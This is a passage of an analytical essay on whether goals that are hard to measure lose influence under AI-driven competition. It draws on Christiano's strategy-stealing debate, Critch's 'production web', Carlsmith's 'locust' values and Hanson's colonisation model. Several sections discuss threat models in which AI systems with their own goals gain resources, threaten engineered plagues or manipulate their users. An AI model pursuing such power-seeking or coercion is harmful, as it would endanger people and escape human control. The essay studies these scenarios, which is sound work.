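If checkable work is easier for AI to learn, models should do better at mathematics problems with definite answers than at projects that need a person's judgement. Recent scores on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems from the research group Epoch AI, fit this. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent in September 2026, according to 李 (2026), in *刚刚，GPT-6 Astra降世！AGI测试干到几乎满分*. Later that month, the QbitAI reporter henry (2026) wrote in *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* that the model had solved the only problem in the set that no AI had previously solved.

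The Remote Labor Index tests AI on real freelance projects, and people judge whether the results are at least as good as a professional's. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 met this standard on 41.3 per cent of projects and GPT-6 Astra on about 21 per cent. GPT-6 Astra did much worse here than on the mathematics problems, which it had almost finished.

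Ease of checking is only one possible reason for the gap. A mathematics problem can be stated in full in a few lines of text. A freelance project may involve drawings, video, several computer programs and a client's taste, and the model has to match work that somebody was willing to pay for. Models also differ on work that computers can check. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that Astra set a record of 170 on Epoch AI's index of mathematical ability. It scored 164 on the corresponding index for software engineering, behind Claude Fable 5.1's 167, although programs can test much of that work too. What each company concentrates on may matter as much as how easily the results can be checked.

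AI systems have also raised their scores on work that has to be judged. The best score on the Remote Labor Index rose more than sixteenfold in about a year, from 2.5 per cent in October 2025. Both sides of the 2021 discussion could have expected this, Ngo because he thought skills would carry over from short tasks to long ones, and Christiano because he thought developers would find ways to please the judges. They disagreed about whether pleasing the judges would mean doing good work. The index can't settle that disagreement because it measures only the judges' approval.

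A study of 100,000 software developers between 2022 and 2026 provides evidence about what happens when AI produces checkable work faster than people can judge it. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* reports that AI tools raised developers' coding activity by up to 180 per cent but releases of finished software by only 30 per cent. 虎嗅's *到处都是AI，到底生产力在哪儿* (2026) gives the results for each stage of the work. Developers using AI agents that worked alongside them produced 741 per cent more lines of code, submitted 65 per cent more pull requests (proposed changes for colleagues to review) and released 20 per cent more software. More new apps appeared in the app stores, but the total time people spent on new apps during their first three months did not increase.

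Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, found a likely reason in records of 300 million work events at 718 firms. They compared firms that adopted AI tools at different times. After firms adopted AI agents, code reviews took longer, reviewers made more comments, and a larger share of code changes needed revision. The agents had sped up the writing of code, and the firms were waiting for people to judge its quality.

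These studies don't show that measurable goals beat unmeasurable ones. A firm can count its releases and users as easily as its lines of code, so the gains can't have shrunk because results were hard to count. A firm that rewarded lines of code would have recorded more than eight times as much output and gained little from most of it. A rival that tracked user numbers would have had a much better target that was just as measurable, as Ngo would have predicted.

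The findings suggest that AI helps least where a person has to judge each step. In the study of 100,000 developers, the researchers estimated that AI's part of the work and the human part are very poor substitutes for each other. If AI's part became 10 per cent cheaper relative to the human part, firms would use only about 2.5 per cent more of it relative to human work. The researchers expect larger gains if AI writes better code or takes over more of the reviewing and other work that follows.

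## Whether a hard-to-measure goal slows accumulation

The baker who wanted a friendlier street fell £60 a day behind her rival because she pursued that goal and profit at the same time. She could instead have run the shop purely for money, as he did, and spent the proceeds on the street when she retired. Her vague goal would then not have put her at a competitive disadvantage, although she might have wasted some of the money when she spent it. If people can usually postpone their vague goals, those goals may be hard to achieve without making it harder to compete for influence.

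### Copy now, spend later

The strategy-stealing assumption says that people can do this. The name comes from a game theory proof about games in which an extra move never hurts. The second player can't have a winning strategy, because the first player could make any opening move and then follow that strategy herself. In Christiano's version, people only need AI that is as good as their rivals' AI at finding ways to gain influence. He told Wei Dai that this doesn't involve watching a rival and copying the rival's actions.

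Christiano imagined a world where people control 99 per cent of resources and AI systems with their own goals control the other 1 per cent. He argued that people could expect to keep their 99 per cent, using a theorem from Jessica Taylor's *Strategies for Coalitions in Unit-Sum Games*. In Taylor's games, each player picks an action and receives a share of a fixed total, under rules that treat all players alike. Suppose 99 of 100 players are on one side. If each of them chooses an action the same way the lone opponent does, all 100 players can expect the same share, so the majority can expect 99 per cent of the total. In general, for any whole number k above 1, a side with (k − 1)/k of the players can secure at least that fraction of the total.

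Minorities have no such guarantee in another of Taylor's games, where everyone picks a number from 1 to 1,000 and only the players who chose the most popular number get anything. A majority that secretly agrees on a random number takes at least 99.9 per cent of the winnings on average, even if the other side has 49 per cent of the players. Taylor also warned that copying is harder in real life, because the best way to gain resources depends on where one is. For example, a baker by a railway station does well by opening at six, but a baker on a quiet street would do badly with the same hours and needs to copy the habit of opening when customers pass.

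The theorem doesn't depend on what the players want their shares for. An endowment and the trustees of a small language community can hire the same fund manager and read the same accounts. Their situations differ only once the trustees start paying teachers and can't tell which lessons work. Franklin's bequest to Boston gives this some support, because it did better in ordinary investments than in loans to tradesmen.

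Joe Carlsmith (2025), in *Video and transcript of talk on "Can goodness compete?"*, illustrates the same separation with parents who hire a security guard to protect the children they love. The guard supplies the labour and the parents direct it, and the guard needn't share their love to do the job well. Carlsmith also distinguishes the difficulty of pointing an AI at a goal, which may be high because the goal is hard to measure, from disadvantages that come from the goal's content. For example, a principal who refuses to lie may lose business every week, even though it is fairly easy to check whether she has lied.

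Christiano admitted that he had no clean argument for his assumption, but he thought it plausible enough to use as a default while looking for ways it could fail. Of the 23 readers who answered a poll on whether one could basically act as if the assumption were true, only four put the chance above 50 per cent, and the median answer was 28 per cent.

### One-off losses and yearly drags

Suppose two principals, a man and a woman, start equally rich, earn the same return and reinvest everything. His goal is easy to check and hers isn't, so she will waste half her money when she spends it. Until then she is as rich as he is, so she can outbid him for land, hire equally good lawyers and give as much to political candidates.

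Now suppose that the vagueness of her goal costs her one percentage point of growth each year instead. After t years, her wealth as a fraction of his is

e^(−0.01 × t)

| Years | Her wealth, if she will waste half at the end | What it can achieve when spent | Her wealth, with a drag of one point a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 50% | 100% |
| 50 | 100% | 50% | 61% |
| 100 | 100% | 50% | 37% |
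| 200 | 100% | 50% | 14% |

If she cares only about what her money will achieve, the drag does less harm than the waste for the first 69 years. But selection depends on how much wealth she holds, which only the drag reduces, and it does so from the start.

A hard-to-measure goal that slows growth by one percentage point a year needn't be decisive. The patient principal with a discount rate of 1 per cent gained four points a year on her impatient rival, and she would still gain three if her goal were hard to measure. But she would keep falling further behind an equally patient rival whose goal was easier to measure, for as long as both kept accumulating.

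Waste can leave growth alone even if she spends a little every year. Under the logarithmic utility used earlier, she spends a fraction of her wealth equal to her discount rate. If half of every pound is wasted, the satisfaction she gets from a year's spending falls from ln(c × W) to

ln(c × W ÷ 2) = ln(c × W) − ln 2

Her utility falls by ln 2 whatever c she chooses, so her best choice of c stays the same, and so does her wealth.

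Whether a hard-to-measure goal slows accumulation depends on whether the agent will accept half as much of what she wants. Suppose trustees who want to keep a language alive have £10 million earning 5 per cent a year, and the language will die without £200,000 worth of good teaching a year. If half of all lessons fail and nobody can tell which half, the trustees have to spend £400,000 a year. Their fund then grows by £100,000 in the first year instead of £300,000.

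### Whether anyone can check influence

The plan to start by accumulating resources assumes that people can check whether they are accumulating them. People can check a bank balance, but strategy-stealing is about effective control over resources, which Christiano counted as hard to measure.

Christiano later illustrated the difference with an imaginary company that makes every decision by testing two options and keeping whichever scores better on a simple metric. The company would use up everything it couldn't measure. Its software would become impossible to maintain, it would lose its customers' goodwill, research would stop, good people wouldn't want to work there, and regulators would turn against it. Each of these losses would reduce the company's influence, so an owner who ran it to pay for a better world would end up with very little to spend.

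Her rival might run his company just as badly, in which case the difficulty would favour neither of them. Christiano worried that some final goals let their owners avoid this difficulty. Suppose the rival wants as many paperclips as possible in 200 years, the stock example of a pointless goal that anyone can count. His AI can compare plans by the number of paperclips it expects at the end. Goodwill, good staff and sound software all raise that number, so the comparison includes their effects even though nobody measures them separately. Someone who wants people to flourish has no final number to work back from. If she has to judge her AI's plans by the accounts, she will miss things every year that his AI takes into account.

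This is the best reason to expect that difficulty of measurement alone would keep putting a goal at a disadvantage. It assumes that an AI trained on predictions people can check after a day or a month can also predict the number of paperclips two centuries ahead. Christiano didn't know whether this would work. If it doesn't, the paperclip enthusiast also has to rely on the accounts.

She could also judge her AI by a measurable goal like his. One commenter suggested that an AI could aim to raise its user's average ability to achieve many different goals, since someone able to paint all the houses blue can probably also pursue what she really wants. She could ask her AI to prepare to make paperclips, statues or almost anything else countable, and then stop before making them. Averaging over many such goals would keep it from buying steelworks that are useful only for paperclips. Christiano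 agreed that a way of measuring this average would be progress, but he thought it would still leave out some things she needs, such as her own safety and her ability to think clearly about what she wants.

### The difficulties on Christiano's list

Christiano gave eleven ways in which strategy-stealing could fail. In a comment, Finnveden identified three kinds of reason for failure: easily checked goals have advantages, people want things other than influence, and some contests aren't over a fixed total, so Taylor's theorem doesn't apply to them.

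Christiano thought the most important difficulty was that people might be able to build clever AI without being able to make it serve them. Finnveden described this as AI being easier to build for goals that are easy to check. Obedient AI removes only part of this problem. In *Operationalizing compatibility with strategy-stealing*, Evan Hubinger (2020) proposed measuring in bits how much better an AI is at some goals than at others. If an AI's plans for making money are typically among the best 1 in 1,024 of all possible plans, it has 10 bits of skill at that goal, because halving the set of possible plans ten times leaves 1 in 1,024. If its plans for improving the world are only among the best 1 in 8, it has 3 bits. Hubinger calls a way of building AI compatible with strategy-stealing if the number of bits is about the same for every value people might want the AI to pursue.

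His example is an AI that tries to do whatever Sundar Pichai, the head of Google, tells it to do. Pichai presumably wants Google to make money and the world to be in a good state, but the AI is much better at making money than at improving the world. He might give it a great deal of power to make money without realising that his other values will lose out, or he might be forced to do so by competition from firms with similar AI.

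Pichai needn't lose any influence in this story. The people who control Google can spend the money on other things later if they want to. His other values are permanently neglected only if that never happens, perhaps because Google always needs the money to keep up with its rivals. Accumulation depends on how good the AI is at gaining influence, and someone who wants a better world can use the same 10 bits as someone who wants a bigger Google. An AI could therefore fail Hubinger's test badly without slowing anyone's accumulation.

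Institutions may also be easier to build around checkable goals. Christiano considered this a real but smaller problem, because institutions are still weak compared with the people in them. A company of 10,000 people may be much cleverer than any one person, but it passes most of its influence on to its workers and owners as wages and dividends. The language trustees can buy its shares and receive the same dividends as the endowment. They are at a disadvantage only if they have to build the whole company around their own goal, or if companies stop answering to their shareholders. A checkable goal doesn't guarantee a good institution, either. Thellusson's trustees only had to make an estate grow, which anyone could check, but after sixty years it was smaller than when they started.

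Simple goals may also make it easier for people to work together. Christiano expected groups with different preferences to reach efficient bargains in the long run, since otherwise there would be some change that all of them preferred. Wei Dai replied that this amounts to saying coordination is easy, when it might be very hard. How hard it is for people with vague goals depends largely on when they have to agree. A thousand people who disagree about what makes a good life can pool their savings in one fund if they agree on each person's share and postpone the argument until they spend the money. If they debate each investment in light of their ideals, and the debates cost 1 per cent of the fund a year, the fund incurs the drag shown in the table.

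Some of Christiano's difficulties have nothing to do with measurement. Wei Dai later illustrated one of them with a small game that only A or B can win. A values her own victory at 3, B's at 2 and a failure by both at 0, while B values only his own victory. A can press a button that gives her a 60 per cent chance of winning and otherwise makes both fail, pass the button to B, or surrender. If she passes it, B will press it, because passing it back would give him only an even chance. Pressing is worth 1.8 to A, passing 1.2 and surrendering 2, so she surrenders. Although she can check every outcome perfectly, she loses because she cares what happens if B wins.

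### Keeping the judge alive

When a person's goal is vague, that person may be the only available means of measuring it. A trust that keeps a harbour light burning can write down its purpose, and its AI could pursue that purpose for centuries without consulting anybody, whereas an AI that serves whatever a particular person wants needs that person. Christiano pointed out that "do what this human wants" is a simple description only for someone who has access to that human. Finnveden therefore counted people's fragility twice, because people want to survive for its own sake and because some of their values need living people who can say, when the time comes, how to spend the money.

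Rivals could exploit people's physical vulnerability. An AI that cares only about paperclips could threaten to release an engineered plague or wreck the natural systems that people depend on. Christiano noted that machines might be vulnerable too, since they depend on complicated infrastructure. As a last resort, people could go into cold storage until the danger passed. He thought this would work, although most people would hate it, and that it would almost certainly never be needed.

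A rival could also leave Paul alive and change his mind. Paul can't avoid every attempt to manipulate him if he wants to keep talking to other people, and if an attempt succeeds, his AI will still do what he says. Carlsmith adds that some values may be easier to persuade people of than others. To protect himself, Paul might have to live in a shelter and hear very little from outside. The harbour trust doesn't need this protection, because its goal is written on a card and persuasion can't change it.

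What protection does to accumulation depends on whether its price rises with her wealth. Suppose a principal has £100 million, earns 5 per cent a year and pays a fixed £1 million a year to stay safe and sane. If she starts with W(0), earns r and pays F each year, her wealth after t years is

W(t) = (W(0) − F ÷ r) × e^(r × t) + F ÷ r

Here F ÷ r is £20 million, the sum that would cover the bill for ever. She can set that much aside at the start and let the other £80 million grow as fast as anyone's. After a century she has about 80 per cent as much as a rival with no such bill, and that percentage then barely changes. So a yearly cost can have the same effect as a one-off loss, as long as it stays the same size while her fortune grows.

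If instead she has to pay 1 per cent of her wealth each year, perhaps because richer people attract more dangerous enemies, she is down to 37 per cent after the century. If she starts with only £10 million, the fixed bill of £1 million bankrupts her in about 14 years. Small principals with goals that only they can judge may need to share the cost of protection.

### An AI that respects mistakes

Wei Dai's main objection to Christiano's essay was that people can undermine their own AI's plans. An AI that people can correct, as Christiano wanted, has to respect its user's wishes even when she is wrong. She will make all kinds of mistakes that an ideal strategist wouldn't, and rivals can exploit them. For example, she may not understand a subtle strategy that a rival's AI has found, and so won't let her own AI use it.

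Christiano answered that her AI would use whatever method the rival's AI had used to find its strategy. Wei Dai objected that her AI, unlike the rival's, has no final goal of its own to plan towards. Christiano replied that it would look for plans that were good for her, and that even if it understood nothing about her, it should do no worse than an AI looking for influence useful for many long-term goals.

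Wei Dai then asked what would happen if she didn't recognise the value of some resource, such as a strategic location, a reputation or a technology that takes years to develop. Christiano thought she would only need to understand the general argument. If she expects her rivals' resources to prove more useful than hers, her AI does better by her own standards when it gathers what they gather.

Wei Dai wasn't convinced, and compared her to someone playing chess against a superhuman AI. The player can see that her opponent is taking better positions, but that doesn't help her. Her only option is to let an AI that plays directly to win choose every move, regardless of her own ideas about how to win.

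The chess comparison shows that interference can do a lot of harm, but the result of a chess game is also easy to check. A player can hand over every move because she knows what winning means and will see at the end whether she has won. If she insisted on approving each move anyway, her mistakes would do just as much harm as they would if winning were hard to measure. Similarly, if an AI's plans would return 5 per cent a year and the plans its owner approves return 4, the owner loses one percentage point a year whether she wants paperclips or happy neighbours. Measurement matters because it affects how much she has to interfere. The owner of a paperclip factory can leave his AI alone and count the paperclips later, while someone who can't trust any count may want to look at every plan.

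In a later exchange, Christiano accepted much of Wei Dai's point. He agreed that people would have failed to build competitive AI if their rivals' systems recognised a valuable resource and theirs didn't, or if theirs couldn't connect the resource with what the users wanted. He treated this as part of the problem of making AI serve people. His earlier reply therefore works for obedient AI if the AI can judge influence as well as any rival's AI and its owner lets it act on that judgement.

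They also disagreed about people who care little for the long run. Christiano proposed setting aside everyone's preferences about the near future. He thought AI systems that care more about the distant future would then have a one-time advantage, but that the basic contest would stay the same. If people with 99 per cent of resources devote half of them to the long run, and a rival devotes all of the other 1 per cent, the rival starts with about 2 per cent of the resources devoted to the long run, and strategy-stealing should keep its share there.

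Wei Dai called this "too glib", because people might wish, after more thought, that they had given the long run much more weight. Even a one-time loss could then deprive them of much of what the universe had to offer. Christiano said he was also worried about people who neglect the future, especially those who hand their resources to a badly designed AI because it seems like a good idea at the time.

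Wei Dai also wondered whether the loss would happen only once, since people's preferences may not be consistent over time. Someone who spends half her savings this January and leaves the rest alone has a one-time loss. If she does the same every January, each time planning to start saving the next year, the loss recurs each year and compounds.

### How long the accumulation lasts

A hard-to-measure goal puts its owner at a disadvantage only when she spends her wealth, provided she can ignore the goal while building that wealth and use the same AI, companies and measures of success as everyone else. If she has to consider the goal in every decision, the disadvantage recurs each year. She may have to do this because she can't trust any proxy for influence, because she needs results from the start, or because her allies won't postpone their arguments about the goal.

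The effect of a yearly drag on growth depends on how long accumulation lasts. Christiano suggested that people might replace interim arrangements of this kind with better ones within about a thousand years, before they had used most of the universe's resources. A drag of one percentage point a year would reduce a principal's wealth relative to her rival's by less than a tenth over ten years. Over a thousand years, it would leave her with about 1/22,000 of the relative wealth she would otherwise have had. To keep even half, she would have to hold the drag below 0.07 points a year.

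## Goals that build power and goals that use it up

A goal can make its owner gain resources more slowly even if she is patient and the goal is easy to measure. A baker who gives her bread away can make all the same investments as a rival who only wants to be rich, but she still falls further behind him every year because the bread she gives away earns her nothing.

### Two equally patient funds

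Suppose two funds start with the same wealth, earn 5 per cent a year and have trustees who discount the future at the same rate. One board wants its fund to be as large as possible, so spending does nothing for it and it reinvests everything. The other board exists to support living people and must spend 2 per cent of its wealth on them each year. By the growth equation, their wealth after 100 years, as a multiple of what they started with, is

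reinvesting fund: e^(0.05 × 100) = 148

supporting fund: e^((0.05 − 0.02) × 100) = 20

The supporting fund began with half of the two funds' combined wealth and now has 12 per cent. More patience would help it only a little. If very patient trustees cut their spending to 1 per cent for the sake of people not yet born, the fund would reach 55 times its starting wealth, but it could match the other fund only if they spent nothing on helping people.

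The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2004), in *The Future of Human Evolution*, distinguished two senses in which one group can outcompete another. The losing group may run out of resources and die, or it may survive, perhaps in undiminished numbers, while its share of the world's wealth keeps shrinking. The supporting fund is losing only in the second, milder sense, even though it has grown twentyfold. Bostrom thought this would still be a disaster if the losers were the ones who cared about anything worthwhile, because their rivals would use up space, sunlight and matter that could have served a better purpose. He also doubted that a group with a tiny share could keep its property for ever.

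The gap depends on whether the fund's spending keeps pace with its wealth. Suppose it starts with £100 million and spends £2 million a year on a few thousand people and, later, on the same number of their descendants. As with the fixed bill for protection, it can set aside £40 million to cover this for ever and let the other £60 million grow as fast as its rival's money. After a century it has 89 times its starting wealth, about 60 per cent as much as its rival, and it then stops falling behind. So someone who wants to keep a fixed number of people comfortable loses much less influence than someone who wants to help more people whenever she can afford to.

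### Liking wealth for its own sake

A patient principal can also lose to an impatient one, if the impatient one enjoys being rich. Suppose a principal's satisfaction in a given year is

ln(c × W) + θ × ln W

where W and c are his wealth and the fraction he spends, as before, and θ (theta) measures how much he cares about owning wealth compared with spending it. If he spends the same fraction for ever, earns a return r and has a discount rate ρ, his total satisfaction, discounted back to today, is

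ln c ÷ ρ + (1 + θ) × (ln W(0) ÷ ρ + (r − c) ÷ ρ²)

The gain from raising c slightly is still 1 ÷ (c × ρ), but the loss from slower growth is now (1 + θ) ÷ ρ², because he also misses the pleasure of owning the wealth. Setting the two equal gives

c = ρ ÷ (1 + θ)

When θ is 0, this reduces to the earlier result that people spend a fraction of their wealth equal to their discount rate. The table shows what happens to an impatient man with a discount rate of 5 per cent as he grows fonder of wealth. He earns 5 per cent a year throughout.

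| θ | Fraction spent each year | Wealth after 100 years, as a multiple |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 1 |
| 1 | 2.5% | 12 |
| 4 | 1% | 55 |
| 9 | 0.5% | 90 |
| 99 | 0.05% | 141 |

An ordinary saver with a discount rate of 1 per cent spends 1 per cent and also reaches 55. If θ is 9, the impatient man's wealth grows half a percentage point a year faster than hers, although his discount rate is five times as high.

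Rehme (2011), in *‘Love of Wealth’ and Economic Growth*, used the same form of utility to describe a planner who runs a whole economy and likes owning capital. In the long run the planner's spending equals wages plus ρ times the capital stock, all divided by 1 + θ, which reduces to the formula above when there are no wages. Rehme found that more love of wealth can make up for less patience in reaching a given stock of capital. With a moderate love of wealth, people consume less at first but more in the end. If the planner loves wealth too much, no best plan exists. These results compare one economy with another, so they don't show who would gain in a contest within a single economy.

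Real people seem to save partly because they like having money. *The spirit of capitalism and savings behavior* uses a preference for wealth to explain why people don't run down their savings after they retire, and why households with and without children save in much the same way. We would expect retirees to spend their savings if people saved only to spend the money later, and childless couples to save less if people saved for their heirs. Fear of a long illness or an expensive nursing home could also explain some of this.

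The impatient man's accounts look like those of an ordinary saver with a discount rate of 0.5 per cent, but he cares much less about the future. He gives satisfaction fifty years away 8 per cent of the weight he gives it today, while an ordinary saver with a discount rate of 1 per cent gives it 61 per cent. If a factory would make both of them richer now and poison a river in fifty years, the impatient man is much more likely to build it. Christiano predicted in 2013 that the most influential people in a thousand years would be those who had cared about that time from the start. The example weakens this prediction, because some of those people might just have enjoyed getting richer every year.

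### The production web

In 2021 the AI researcher Andrew Critch told a story about companies that automate their management to keep up with their rivals. The most automated firms in materials, construction and utilities begin to trade mainly with one another and eventually form a "production web" that needs nothing from outside. They keep producing while farmland, drinking water and finally oxygen run short. When Christiano asked what was driving this, Critch answered that entities that plan to use their resources only to acquire more tend to beat those that want something else, such as good relationships between people and their children. He agreed that investment would have to approach 100 per cent, because anyone who invested less would fall behind.

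Christiano accepted that competition makes firms produce and save a great deal, but said this "doesn't say anything about what the society does with the ultimate proceeds". A firm that serves its shareholders can automate, join the same network and produce as efficiently as any other, and its shareholders can still decide how to use the money.

He also thought that entities which only accumulate would win "very, very slowly". He imagined a person who saves 95 per cent of her income while everyone else saves 99 per cent. By the time the economy had grown 10,000 times larger, he estimated, her share of it would have fallen by about half. The growth equation makes the loss somewhat smaller. If others save a fraction S of their income, she saves a fraction s, and their wealth has grown by a factor G, then her wealth compared with theirs has changed by a factor of

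G^(s ÷ S − 1)

With Christiano's numbers this is 0.69, so she has lost about a third. The number of years doesn't appear in the formula, so if AI made the economy grow ten times faster, she would lose that third sooner, but she would have lost no more by the time the economy had grown 10,000 times larger.

The supporting fund did much worse than this. When its rival had grown only 148-fold, the fund had about a seventh of the rival's wealth. It was spending 40 per cent of its income, whereas Christiano's saver spends 5 per cent. So the disagreement depends largely on how much people with good values need to spend while they are still competing. Christiano thought that keeping people safe at their present standard of living would cost very little in a fast-growing economy. He added that taxes already move more than this from heavy savers to light savers, and that war typically takes far more.

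Critch conceded that in the long run the cost of supporting people is tiny. He was more worried about the early years, and gave the example of two cultures, A and B, that both have powerful AI and want to preserve human values. Within A, a subculture emerges that cares only about efficient business. It makes A more productive, A starts to threaten B, and B responds by letting a similar subculture grow. No single step is big enough to make the leaders of A and B negotiate, and by the time they want to, the subcultures have most of the power.

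Christiano asked why the subculture would be better at gaining influence, since people who care about human flourishing can invest their money too. Critch replied that the easiest way for those people to gain influence would often be to copy the subculture or invest in it, and that its members would cooperate easily because they all wanted the same thing. Christiano doubted this, arguing that an American widget maker that gave its best ideas to Chinese widget makers out of a shared love of widgets would lose to an American competitor that charged for them. Critch suggested that two monopolies might agree to charge each other less when both would gain, but firms that serve their shareholders could make the same deal.

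Christiano's argument about reinvestment is stronger. Critch's example would work just as well if everyone saved the same amount, because his subculture gains power when the people who run the economy come to want different things from the people they run it for. That is closer to the trouble Franklin and Thellusson had with their trustees.

### Locusts

In his talk on whether goodness can compete, Carlsmith described the extreme case of a goal that builds power. He imagined "locust-like" value systems, whose only aim is to grow and consume resources as fast as possible. Even someone who wants paperclips gathers resources to use later, but a locust, an agent with these values, has no later use for them. It might burn a whole galaxy to reach the next one 1 per cent faster, which someone who wants paperclips would see as a terrible waste of metal.

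Carlsmith thought people often confuse this with a race that everyone would rather avoid. Two states that build weapons out of fear of each other would both prefer smaller arsenals and more money for other things. They may fail to agree, but both have a reason to try, and better technology for making and checking promises could help. A locust has no reason to agree because it likes building weapons. Carlsmith compared it to a leopard, which won't cooperate in return when someone cooperates with it. Holding back may make sense in an arms race, where the other side might do the same, but holding back against a locust only gives it an advantage.

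An audience member pointed out that no full locusts exist today and that any real ones would start out as half-locusts. Carlsmith replied that there would still be a gradient, with an advantage for those who care more about power for its own sake. The table suggests that someone who values wealth for its own sake but still spends a little already has most of the locust's advantage. A locust corresponds to an infinite θ, at which spending falls to zero. Raising θ from 0 to 9 adds 4.5 percentage points to the impatient man's growth, and raising it from 9 to infinity adds only another half a point.

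The table leaves out the destruction of resources to expand faster. An altruist who cares about the distant future as much as the present, and who can postpone her goal, also spends nothing on it while she accumulates resources. A locust can outpace her only if there are faster ways to expand that destroy things she wanted to use. Whether such ways exist depends on the physics of space travel and warfare, and Carlsmith said he was not an expert on these. One reader of the talk thought it about 80 per cent likely that whoever reaches resources first can defend them using few resources, and so expected unrestrained locusts to reduce the future's value by around a fifth.

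Carlsmith himself thought the best futures would probably require people to stop locust-like agents from arising or growing too powerful. He found the amount of control this might take frightening. He also admitted that it was slightly unfair to test good values against the most awkward opponent he could think of, because nobody knows whether competition would ever produce one.

### The wildfire and the slow payload

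In *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, Hanson (1998) had already worked out how selection could produce something like a locust. In his model, colonists land at a star system, build up its industry for a while and then launch small ships, called seeds, towards other systems. Nobody can enforce property rights over empty systems, so each one goes to whoever gets there first.

Suppose that one seed in a hundred survives the journey, and that a colony could build a thousand seeds if it waited long enough, so that ten would survive. Colonists who left after building only a hundred would still replace themselves, and they would be further ahead. Hanson showed that at the leading edge this continues until, on average, exactly one seed from each system survives to found another colony. Any family line that could grow in numbers could give up some of that growth for speed, and its descendants would pull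 ahead of those who hadn't. So the colonists at the front have no resources to spare for anything that doesn't help them stay there.

Hanson compared the result to a wildfire that burns the easy kindling and leaves the slow-burning trunks. The colonists ignore resources that take too long to exploit, and if those who fall behind keep their ancestors' values, they hurry to catch up instead of settling down to build a lasting civilisation. Competition has left the colonists with a single goal, but in a steadily advancing wave they have infinite patience for any investment whose returns keep up with the front.

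The model needs colonists with varied values, colonies free to act on those values, and enough time for selection to work. *Space races* questions whether there would be enough time. If each ship can travel very far before it settles, a civilisation can cross the reachable universe in a few generations, so selection has much less opportunity to change what its members want.

Bostrom described how a similar loss could happen without anyone leaving home. In one story, people copy their minds into computers and hire specialist programs to do their arithmetic, talk to their clients and manage their lives. Those who insist on doing these things themselves, like people who knit their own cardigans, eventually lose out to the rest. The economy might end up containing a great deal of intelligence but nobody who is conscious. In his other story, the workers stay conscious but do only repetitive work.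 Bostrom called those who keep consciousness, friendship and play "eudaemonic agents".

He then considered why such agents might need help to keep paying for the things they value, when governments don't usually tax investment to protect people's spending on holidays. Richer rivals might rob the eudaemonic agents or lobby for laws that favour themselves, and the agents' own descendants might lose interest in the old pleasures. Even if nobody stole anything or changed their mind, a million people might all want happy beings to exist in the distant future while each leaves it to the others to pay.

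Carl Shulman, who writes about the long-run future, argued in 2012 that good values might put a civilisation at almost no disadvantage in a race through space. He imagined two neighbouring civilisations: the Locusts, who care only about expanding, and the Eudaimonians, who want star systems full of people with rich and happy lives. The Eudaimonians can expand at nearly full speed until they reach the most distant galaxies and only then start to create those lives.

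The Eudaimonians' probes need to carry extra instructions about what to do at the end. But any probe that can build factories at a distant star already carries an enormous amount of data, and the instructions might add only one part in a billion. Since data makes up a small part of a probe's mass, Shulman suggested that the Eudaimonians might travel slower by one part in a trillion. Over 10 billion light years, they would fall a hundredth of a light year behind the Locusts. If the two civilisations had started 10 light years apart, a single collision with a meteorite could matter more than that lag.

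In an endless universe even this would eventually be fatal, because the Locusts would get far enough ahead to surround the Eudaimonians. But the universe is expanding and only galaxies within some billions of light years are reachable, so the race ends before the gap can grow that large. Digital copying with error correction can also keep the instructions intact. The Eudaimonians would even burn resources for speed when this gained them more than it destroyed. They would stop as the empty systems ran out and the gains shrank, while the Locusts would carry on burning the systems they held.

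One commenter agreed, provided the Eudaimonians started with a large part of the frontier and had the self-control to compete as hard as everyone else before they stopped. The reply was that programming self-control into a probe is easier than finding it in a person.

Shulman's figures are guesses, but his argument holds even if they are inaccurate, since a penalty a million times larger would still be only one part in a million. However, it applies only to goals that can be postponed. A probe can carry instructions for a billion years without acting on them, but a fund that supports people has to feed them this week. For people already alive, the case for optimism depends on Christiano's point that they need only a small part of a growing income. If they also want to enjoy a large part of the growth as it happens, Shulman's argument doesn't help them.

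### Spending that pays for itself

Some spending on people brings the money back. A baker who pays for her staff to see a doctor may lose fewer days to illness, and one who never cheats a supplier may get better credit. Suppose that an owner earns 5 per cent a year if she spends nothing on her workers' health. If she spends h per cent of her wealth on it each year, her return rises by 2 × √h percentage points, so the first pounds do the most good. Her wealth then grows, in per cent a year, at

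5 + 2 × √h − h

| Spent on health each year | Growth of her wealth |
|---|---|
| 0% | 5.0% |
| 1% | 6.0% |
| 2% | 5.8% |
| 4% | 5.0% |
| 6% | 3.9% |

An owner who loves her workers and spends 4 per cent on them grows as fast as a miser who spends nothing. A rival who doesn't care about his workers, but works out how much spending on them maximises growth, will spend 1 per cent and outgrow both. Competition protects the spending that increases growth, whatever the owner's reason for it, and penalises the rest.

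An owner who spends close to the best level loses little. If the loving owner spends 2 per cent, twice what the calculating rival spends, she falls behind by less than a fifth of a percentage point a year and still has 84 per cent as much as he does after a century. So if a goal overlaps with what makes people productive, an owner can pursue it well beyond the most profitable level without losing much influence.

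The overlap can disappear when technology changes. Bostrom considered whether dancing, poetry and expensive parties might survive because they show that a person is healthy, clever or rich, but he doubted that this would last. Lenders already prefer a bank statement to a Rolex, and future auditors might be able to check someone's abilities directly for much less than a party costs. Some displays are worthless anyway, as when Kwakiutl chiefs in the American Northwest competed for status by publicly destroying huge amounts of property.

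Trust may be safer, because anyone who wants partners has to give them some reason to rely on him. But this is a reason to be trustworthy only towards people who have something to offer. As Carlsmith noted, it doesn't extend to the weak. A firm that relies on its workers has a reason to look after their health, but it loses that reason if machines replace them.

### When an accumulator can stop

Someone who accumulates for the sake of a later goal has to stop at some point, and her rivals may then overtake her. Suppose she stops reinvesting and spends her whole return of 5 per cent, while an equally rich rival reinvests everything. If he needs k times her wealth to overpower her, and his wealth grows faster than hers by g a year, she is safe for

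ln k ÷ g

years. If he needs ten times her wealth, she has 46 years. If he needs a thousand times as much, she has 138. By spending only 2 per cent a year she could stretch these to 115 and 345 years. Even a very strong defence gives her only a limited time unless something stops her rival's growth or makes her wealth impossible to take.

Assadi, in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, set out what would have to be true for people to be free of this pressure. He used the term "evolutionary future" for one in which competition takes the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen, and named three conditions that could prevent it: a world government, strong coordination between many independent powers, or a strong and lasting advantage for defenders. He thought it hard to see how anything else could. If nothing else can, then

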